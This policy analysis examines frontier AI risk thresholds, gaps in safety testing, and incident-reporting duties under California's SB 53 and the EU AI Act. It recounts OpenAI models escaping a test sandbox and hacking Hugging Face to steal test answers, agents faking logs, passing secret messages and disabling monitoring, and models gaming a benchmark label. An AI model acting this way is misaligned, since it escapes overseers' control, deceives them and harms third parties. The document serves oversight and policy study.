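This test is much closer to the danger than a set of biology questions, but OpenAI still had to use its judgement. Its Critical threshold requires unaided attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the experts had tried two. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.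 OpenAI could have read "many" more strictly and rated Astra High, but it chose Critical, the more cautious rating, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

### Setting limits on risk instead of capability

Capability thresholds don't account for how likely an attack is. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies also set limits on risk, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For example, a company might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a given amount of criminal damage.

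They recommended using these limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. In the invented example, suppose a regulator accepts at most 10 extra expected deaths a year from the attack. With ten attempts a year and 200 deaths per success, each attempt's chance of success can rise by at most 10 ÷ (10 × 200) = 0.005, or half a percentage point, from 1% to 1.5%. If the other steps stay the same, the model can raise the chance of managing the third step from 10% to no more than 15%. The lab would set its capability threshold at that amount of help and look for a test score that corresponds to it.

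A limit on expected deaths helps a lab treat different dangers consistently. A lab that writes its cyber and biology thresholds separately may accept far more expected deaths from one danger than from the other without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Capability thresholds also ignore likelihood, so they can be too strict, for example when attackers can't get access to the model or society has improved its defences.

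Koessler and colleagues also saw serious objections to setting limits on risk. Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, partly because a general-purpose model could contribute to harm in so many ways. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Somebody has to decide how much harm a model's benefits would justify, and the researchers thought regulators could do this more legitimately than companies. They concluded that limits on risk should inform decisions but not settle them until the estimates improve.

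A limit on risk also has the problem of shifting baselines that *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* raised in 2026. If the lab in the invented example compared each new model only with the last one, six models in a row could each stay within a limit of half a percentage point and together raise the chance of success from 1% to 4%. The limit therefore needs a fixed starting point, such as the tools of 2021.

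### Risk estimates in words

Labs and regulators have since moved towards estimating risk, but mostly without numbers. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, lets companies rate a risk in words. In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised the description of its process to include explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 it added more capability levels in some areas.

Anthropic has gone furthest. Its first policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", in GovAI's words. Since February 2026 it has also published Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models after accounting for safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used the August report to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm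 from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

An estimate like this is hard to check because one reader might take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million. For a disaster that killed a million people, that is the difference between 1,000 expected deaths and one. Outside reviewers can still examine the reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which rated the risk "very low". In its original review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

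The August report also included a risk that no capability test could have revealed. Anthropic had filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, but according to the headline in The Next Web, they were off in 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. A lab can use a capability threshold to decide whether it needs filters, but to estimate the remaining risk, it also has to consider how often the filters fail or don't run.

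### Why aviation and nuclear power can use numbers

US aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 100 million hours a year would average one such failure every ten years.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes two limits used in Britain's nuclear industry. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between such limits, many industries require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protections until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. US nuclear regulators use numerical goals less directly, to help decide whether plants need new safety requirements. Koessler and colleagues wanted AI companies to use risk limits in a similar way, to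 set the capability levels that trigger safeguards.

Labs have seldom adopted such limits, mainly because they can't calculate whether a model meets them. An aircraft engineer can test a part for thousands of hours and study decades of accident records. Nobody has comparable records of mass-casualty attacks carried out with an AI model's help, and attackers' methods and motives are less stable than the physics of metal fatigue. In the invented example, raising the guess about attempts from two a year to 100 multiplied the expected deaths by 50. If the estimate could be wrong by that much, comparing it with a limit of one in a million would mean little.

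Companies may also be reluctant to publish the number of deaths they would accept. Aviation and nuclear regulators set or recommend limits, sometimes after public consultation, so companies in those industries don't have to choose this number alone. Neither California's law nor the EU's AI Act sets or recommends such a limit for AI.

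## Which dangers get the testing effort, and which get little?

Labs rarely publish how much testing effort each danger gets. One of the few figures available comes from OpenAI, which ran an automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in GPT-6 Astra. It estimates that one part of the search used the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single A100, an older AI chip. But the search covered the cyber and biological safeguards together, and the estimate leaves out the computing used by the models that carried out the attacks, so it doesn't show how much effort OpenAI puts into testing for either danger.

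System cards, the safety reports that labs publish with new models, are better evidence of priorities because they show which dangers labs test for and which outside specialists took part. In OpenAI's card for Astra, most tests concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and misbehaviour by the model itself. None specifically covers manipulation or chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

### A count of the tests for GPT-6 Astra

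The table counts the tests of dangerous abilities and behaviour that OpenAI ran itself and described in the main part of the Astra card. A set of questions counts as one test, however long it is. The count includes two biological tests that OpenAI is retiring, but excludes tests of how well the safeguards block users.

| Danger | Tests | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 10 | Fixing failed virology experiments, predicting how proteins behave |
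| Chemical weapons | 0 | OpenAI uses the biological results as indicators |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | 0 | |
| Cyberattacks | 8 | Six automated benchmarks, and attacks on a browser and an operating system |
| AI self-improvement | 5 | Debugging research experiments, training small models |
| Misbehaviour by the model | 8 | Ignoring restrictions, misleading users |
| Evading monitoring | 8 | Hiding sabotage, failing tests on purpose |
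| Harmful manipulation | 0 | |

Counting tests is a crude measure, because a quiz of 60 questions counts as one test and so does the attack on a web browser that took Astra 41 hours in total. Some of the tests for misbehaviour and for evading monitoring reuse the same tasks, so another reader might count fewer.

The three categories that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework account for 23 of the 39 tests. The other 16 concern loss of control, which California and the EU cover but OpenAI's framework doesn't track as a category. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) keeps the same three categories.

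OpenAI tests weaker models less. For GPT-6 Luna, a fast and cheap model released later in September, it ran only the four biological tests for the High level. It skipped the harder biological tests because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all four. OpenAI reported six tests of misbehaviour for Luna and seven for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra. It ran four of the monitoring tests on GPT-6 Sol and none on Luna.

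### Where outside testers work

The outside organisations that tested Astra mostly worked on the same dangers. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra's biology skills, and the security company Irregular tested its hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined whether Astra would attack targets outside its task or sabotage safety research, and ran four more tests related to monitoring. Apollo Research looked for strategic deception. The card describes no outside test of manipulation.

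Governments' priorities look similar, judging by what they have made public. The British institute's published work on Astra was about loss of control, and the classified American benchmark created by the June 2026 order measures only cyber capabilities.

Outside testers also get different amounts of time. Apollo had three days with Astra, two of them with full-speed access. It found little misbehaviour but concluded that this was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the time was so short. SecureBio had much longer with the next version. It received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). That is 15 working days, compared with the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice describes as suitable for most risks. These figures come from different releases,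 so they don't prove that OpenAI always gives biologists more time.

The extra time was useful. SecureBio reported that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every request. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout.

### What public benchmarks leave out

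Labs also report scores on public benchmarks, standard sets of questions that anyone can use. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how many of these questions are relevant to the EU's Code. They reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, picked five benchmarks that these companies use, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions.

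The researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which of the Code's capabilities and tendencies each question tested. They first compared its labels with human experts' labels on 597 questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
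|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The benchmarks also had no questions on whether a model would collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. The large question counts overstate the testing effort. Most of the hallucination questions come from a general knowledge exam, and the method treats any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

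Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show compliance with the EU's rules. Labs mostly use separate tests for these dangers, so the results don't show that labs ignore them. The researchers' review found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used tests from SecureBio, which were not among the six benchmarks. One virology test in the Astra card has 322 questions, 19 times as many as the study found on all CBRN weapons.

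The study also shows how much a coverage figure depends on definitions. When the researchers grouped their results under the Code's four risks, manipulation accounted for 88.2% of all questions, because they counted hallucination and bias as parts of it. Questions directly about manipulation, persuasion or deception make up 0.3%. A company could cite the first figure to claim that it tests thoroughly for manipulation, even if it had hardly tested for it. Loss of control accounted for 0.4%, and nearly all of those questions concern "misalignment with human intent". Most of them are exam questions about ethical theories, which a model can answer perfectly and still disobey its operator.

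### Manipulation: a legal duty without a published test

Harmful manipulation is a good case for seeing whether a definition changes testing, because the documents have both dropped and added it. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Three months later, the EU's Code required signatories to assess manipulation, and OpenAI signed it.

The Code led OpenAI to include manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, with influence operations and election interference as examples. But OpenAI sets no risk tiers for manipulation, as it does for the other three dangers, and only describes its approach as exploratory in a short paragraph. The Astra card, published four months later, has no section on manipulation.

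There is no public evidence that the EU's definition led OpenAI to test a model for manipulation before release. OpenAI may have run tests that it hasn't published, or has reported only to the EU's AI Office.

OpenAI argues that many of these risks "are best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring". This makes some sense for propaganda, because a campaign's success depends on its accounts, audience and timing, and testing how convincing one message is reveals little about them. A company that monitors its own service might notice 200 accounts asking for the same slogan in different voices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, credits OpenAI with publishing regular reports on the malicious uses it has disrupted.

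However, monitoring comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. It also shows what people ask the model to write, but not whether readers believe the text. And a search for malicious customers would miss a model that manipulates users without being told to.

Testing before release is also more feasible than OpenAI's position implies. For Astra, the company simulated long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, using an artificial user that responds to the model. Testers could use the same method to test whether a model can lead a simulated user towards a false belief. Simulated users may not change their minds as people do, so the results would need checking against trials with volunteers. But OpenAI still uses the biological tests, which are imperfect stand-ins too.

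Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a capability threshold for manipulation to its own framework. The Future of Life Institute lists the addition as progress but recommends that the company make its thresholds measurable. Even with a vague threshold, staff must decide whether each new model has reached it. Google signed the same Code as OpenAI, so the difference between the two companies comes from what each chose to put in its own framework, not from the law.

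### Why biology gets more tests than other weapons

California's law and the EU's Code both put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category, so the definitions can't explain why ten tests cover biology and none cover the other three.

Much of the explanation is that biologists can test parts of a dangerous skill with relatively harmless material. In OpenAI's four current tests for the Critical level, Astra had to predict:

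- how well variants of a virus used in genetic engineering would assemble;
- how small changes would affect a well-studied human protein;
- which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter, based on experiments with viruses that couldn't reproduce;
- how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve over 30 days.

Companies and university researchers supplied the data, much of it unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. OpenAI also held a two-day workshop where 25 scientists and biosecurity experts helped decide which obstacles to test for.

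Even so, good biological tests are hard to make. In one of the tests OpenAI is retiring, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model worked out that only one would, because a label in the test software included "single_true".

OpenAI gives nuclear weapons less attention because much of the knowledge is secret and fissile material is hard to get. Those reasons apply less well to radiological weapons, which OpenAI discusses in the same passage. Someone who used ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material wouldn't need fissile material. Such an attack might kill few people, but cleaning up a city centre could cost more than the $1 billion in California's definition.

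OpenAI gives a different reason for concentrating on biology over chemistry, which is that biological attacks could be more severe. That is reasonable, since a pathogen, unlike a poison gas, can reproduce and spread. But a model's skill at fixing virology experiments is weak evidence of whether it could help somebody make a nerve agent. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would meet California's definition, and none of the ten tests measures that danger directly.

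### The growth of loss-of-control testing

In August 2025, Prandi and colleagues reported that the public benchmarks they examined had no questions about evading oversight. A year later, loss of control took up more of OpenAI's Astra card than any subject before it. Pages 20 to 70 of the PDF version cover the model's alignment and how well people can monitor it.

In the largest of these tests, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next step in a simulated workspace. Another model then checked for 11 categories of misbehaviour, up from six in earlier versions. It flagged 34 serious cases for Astra, such as using a password without permission, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

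OpenAI has also started to test how its agents treat other agents. In one test, an agent finds a message board with instructions to do something improper, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. Self-replication still gets little attention. The closest test is for hidden sabotage, where the secret task can be to transfer protected model weights.

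Legal definitions probably explain only part of this growth. OpenAI built one of the tests in response to the Hugging Face breach. The test gives a model a nearly impossible hacking task and places an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The UK institute based a new test on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. In a simulation, Astra attacked such projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

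Companies also have a commercial reason to run these tests, whether or not any law mentions loss of control, because few customers will pay for an agent that spends their money without asking. In simulated office work designed to provoke mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%.

More tests don't necessarily provide more certainty. OpenAI reports that Apollo found signs of test awareness in Astra's reasoning in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, running more tests won't reveal the problem. Most of the tests also concern overreach in coding or office work, and none traces how such behaviour could lead to deaths on the scale in California's definition.

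### Harms that no listed cause covers

Labs test for some harms that are unlikely to meet a definition of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. California's definition probably excludes such deaths, however many there are, because it counts only harm from a single incident. OpenAI still tests for this danger in simulated conversations, and has separate tests for users under 18. Lawsuits, bad publicity and concern for users probably explain this testing better than any official definition does.

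Labs are less likely to test for slow harms that have no obvious victim. Suppose millions of people came to rely on a few models for news and gradually stopped checking it. The damage to public debate could be enormous, but there would be no single incident and nobody in particular to sue. A threat model that starts with an attacker and ends with an event is badly suited to such harms.

Discrimination is different because some of it is already easy to measure. One benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96% of the bias questions that Prandi and colleagues counted. It is narrow, covering nine protected characteristics from a mostly Western point of view, but it is easy to run, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results from it. The Astra card still has no section on discrimination, so an easy test does not guarantee that a system card will cover a danger.

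Concentration of power may be the hardest danger to test for. A tester could check whether a model refuses to help an official cancel an election. But a company or government could also gain excessive power with a model that behaves perfectly and does whatever its owner asks. A lab assessing this danger would have to assess its own influence, which gives it a conflict of interest.

Military use is another gap. The Future of Life Institute added it to the Index in 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had gradually dropped their bans on it. The institute cites a strike during the American campaign against Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the company's model. The reported death toll is more than twice California's threshold, whether or not the model contributed. But the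 state's law excludes lawful federal activity, and the three causes of harm it covers don't include a mistaken decision that people make with a model's help.

Critics say that short lists of causes leave important harms untested. Ziosi and colleagues said this about fundamental rights, and members of the European Parliament said something similar about the Code. Defenders can reply that other laws and tests deal with these harms. Equality law covers biased hiring, courts hear wrongful-death claims, and OpenAI says its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

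The defenders' reply is convincing when a harm has an identifiable victim and somebody to hold responsible. The suicide cases show that lawsuits can give companies a reason to test, but only after people have died. The reply is much weaker for gradual damage to society, where often nobody can sue. Equality law also usually applies to the employer that uses a biased model, and employers can't examine a model as thoroughly as the lab that built it.

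### How much definitions explain

Comparing companies gives some idea of how much definitions matter. For the summer 2026 Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Its "Risk assessment" section covers tests for dangerous capabilities, uplift trials and outside testing. Its "Current harms" section includes safety benchmarks, privacy and how companies handle incidents.

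| Company | Published safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | C- |
| Z.ai | No | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

Every company with a framework got a higher grade for risk assessment than every company without one. This fits the idea that a company tests more for severe dangers once it has defined them in writing. But the causation could run the other way, since a company that already tests its models will find a framework easier to write. The grades also come from an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, and they are averages of expert opinion.

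The grades for Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) are better evidence. Both failed on risk assessment but did better than Meta and xAI on current harms. The Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to China's regulatory environment. That suggests official priorities can change what companies work on, even if those companies don't write their own frameworks.

A company's own thresholds can also create work for it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model High for self-improvement, a level the September version of Astra had not reached. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level. The threat modelling OpenAI published in September covered biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Mowshowitz's outline of the November card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) also includes threat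 modelling for self-improvement.

The reasons labs test for cyberattacks are nearly impossible to separate. Almost every official definition includes cyberattacks, and software can check automatically whether an attack worked. There is also a market for the same skills. OpenAI offers approved security teams a version of Astra with looser restrictions. That version completes 92% of their test requests to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 2.4% under the standard settings. Labs would probably test hacking ability thoroughly even if no law mentioned it.

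Mistral's case suggests that a legal definition has little effect until somebody enforces it. The company committed to assessing all four of the EU Code's risks when it signed the Code in 2025, but it still received an F for risk assessment. The Commission could not impose fines until August, after the period the Index covers, so the next edition may show whether enforcement makes a difference.

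## When must a lab report an incident, and why did the 2026 breakouts fall outside the rules?

California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, but a state official testified that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. The breach injured nobody, and California's definition mostly covers events that kill or injure people.

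### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the text, a developer must report an event if:

1. somebody accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. people lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

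New York and Illinois use the same definition. Deception is the only item on the list that can count without any harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell any of the three states until somebody got hurt. A loss of control that destroyed $900 million of equipment would not be reportable if it injured nobody, although one that broke a person's arm would be.

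The definition was wider in July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a draft of the bill. That draft covered any unauthorised access to the weights, any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and deception even without evidence of a higher catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed all three by September. The committee lists the narrowing of incident categories among several changes legislators made to address opposition to the bill.

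The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a safety framework. The report can be very short, but it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public can't request these reports under California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary each year for legislators and the governor.

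### How long a developer has

New York and Illinois kept California's definition but shortened the deadline, as New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) show. The EU's Code of Practice sets several deadlines, depending on the harm.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
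| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | Knows enough to reasonably believe that it occurred | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
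| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. A company in California could spend three weeks deciding whether an event qualifies, then argue that it "discovered" a critical safety incident only at the end. New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument, because their 72 hours begin once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

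The 24-hour rule has a gap in all three states. An event that poses an imminent risk to life triggers the rule only if it already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose an agent takes over a hospital's computers on Monday and the first patient is harmed on Wednesday. Read literally, the rule does not apply on Monday or Tuesday, when a warning would help most, unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

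### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code gives signatories the following deadlines for a first report:

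- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, or a model's copying of its own weights to an outside system;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

Cybersecurity breaches are an addition to the Act's own definition. A provider must report a cyberattack sooner than a death, presumably because an attack can still be spreading. It must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

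Some invented cases, and one like the Hugging Face breach, show how differently the two systems work:

| Event | Reportable in California? | Reportable under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Spies copy a model's weights without injuring anyone | No | Yes, within 5 days |
| A hospital assistant built on a model recommends a dose that kills one patient | Probably not, because nobody lost control of the model | Yes, within 10 days |
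| A model's biased scores break equality law in thousands of hiring decisions | No | Probably, within 15 days |
| An agent switches off its monitoring during routine work and hides this, without causing further harm | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not |
| An agent hacks another company during an internal test, without injuring anyone | Probably not | Probably, within 5 days, unless the Act's research exemption applies |

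The EU's list is longer, but it still consists mostly of harms. California's deception category can cover a warning sign that the EU's definition would not.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that the results would be accurate, and it confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

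Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported more than 17,000 automated actions. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

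In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent investigation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators access covering only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. It also asked them not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how well it investigated and fixed the problem, and they agreed.

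### Did the law require a report?

Soon after the breach, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena (2026) applied the state definition to these facts in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They quickly ruled out the three categories that require actual harm and split the remaining one, deception, into three elements.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which arguably deceived the company. But they may just have used every available means to finish the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log that a developer uses to supervise an agent is hard to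 call anything but deception, so the case for this element is now much stronger than when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

The law's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to provoke deception, such as one that tempts a model to lie about switching off its monitor. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that it arguably falls outside the exception. KQED overstates the exception when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

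Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the potential consequences of its actions, and a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

There is a reasonable argument that California's rules did cover the breakouts. The state's definition of catastrophic risk lists three causes, including unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the models did both. An attack on a hospital network or a power company could have begun in much the same way. But the law requires the incident to "demonstrate" the increase in risk, and a company can reasonably answer that one break-in at an AI platform doesn't demonstrate it.

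The company also makes this judgement first, usually before anyone outside the company has the facts. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce the information that shows how serious an event was. Under the current wording, a developer needs much of that information to know whether it has to report the event.

A less famous event may fit the definition better. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If this happened during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the agents' behaviour was deceptive and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Because reports to the state are confidential, the public can't tell whether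 OpenAI filed one.

### What California's officials and legislators said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

That limit makes sense for ordinary cybercrime. If criminals stole OpenAI's payroll records, an office that tracks catastrophic risk from AI would learn little from the theft. At Hugging Face, however, the AI company's own models carried out the attack. Snow's testimony also predates the evidence that METR and Redwood Research published about the faked logs. The office's later statement explains the law's purpose but doesn't apply the definition to that evidence.

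Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first anonymised summary may help clarify this. But if no company has reported anything, readers won't know whether there were no incidents, none that qualified, or some that a company failed to report.

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. In July, Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, though unfinished. By September, he was arguing that SB 1047 would have covered the breach because it required reports in several circumstances.

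Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have made a report more likely. The bill would have required one within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, such as a model autonomously doing something no user had requested. The incident didn't have to involve deception or injury, and the bill made no exception for evaluations. But OpenAI could still have disputed the hardest question, which is whether the breach increased the risk of critical harm.

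The July 2025 draft of SB 53 might have worked better here. It covered loss of control that damaged property, however small the damage. If Hugging Face's losses counted as damage to its "rights in money or property", OpenAI would have had to report the breach whether or not anyone thought it made a catastrophe more likely.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Other officials pursued the case under laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how a group of 15 states pressed the company for answers. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance.

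Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards, then misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that the company ignored obvious signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

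SB 53's definition covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company could therefore lose control of its agents 80 times in a year without hurting anyone and have nothing to report under that category. The complaint may also use "loss of control" more loosely than a safety researcher would, since an agent that escapes a sandbox for ten minutes is a much smaller problem than one nobody can shut down.

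OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its notices to affected organisations. OpenAI does not address the figure of 80 in the statement as Boone and Smalley quote it. It has a point about other labs, because Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts, but this is a weak defence if Bonta can prove that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

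In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), Bonta compares the case to one about an unsafe car or toy and calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". He wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the total would be $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for one violation of SB 53. It could be much larger if the court counted each customer whom OpenAI misled. More importantly, Bonta has asked for a court order that would change how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the practices at issue.

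A court could therefore decide how carefully a lab must test dangerous models without interpreting "critical safety incident". But a lawsuit is a slow substitute for an incident report. California filed this one four months after the breach.

### Did EU law cover the breach?

The breach fits the Code of Practice more easily than it fits California's law. A cyberattack by a provider's model is close to the Code's description of a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement between 16 and 21 July, its report would have been due between 21 and 26 July. The breach might also meet the Act's own definition if it caused serious harm to property or exposed personal data in breach of people's rights, depending on what the models took or damaged.

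OpenAI's best argument against any duty is the research exemption in Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and one of the models was unreleased. Some lawyers think the Act therefore does not apply to any part of the episode.

The argument has several weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol was released to a limited group in June and more widely in July. If OpenAI had put it on the EU market before the attack, the exemption would not cover the model's part in the breach. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that come from a model's development, which would make little sense if the rules covered nothing before release. OpenAI and the Code's other signatories also committed to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle.

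Article 2(8) also states that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This exception is a poor fit for the attack on Hugging Face's live servers, which was an accident. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI intended to test the models on Hugging Face.

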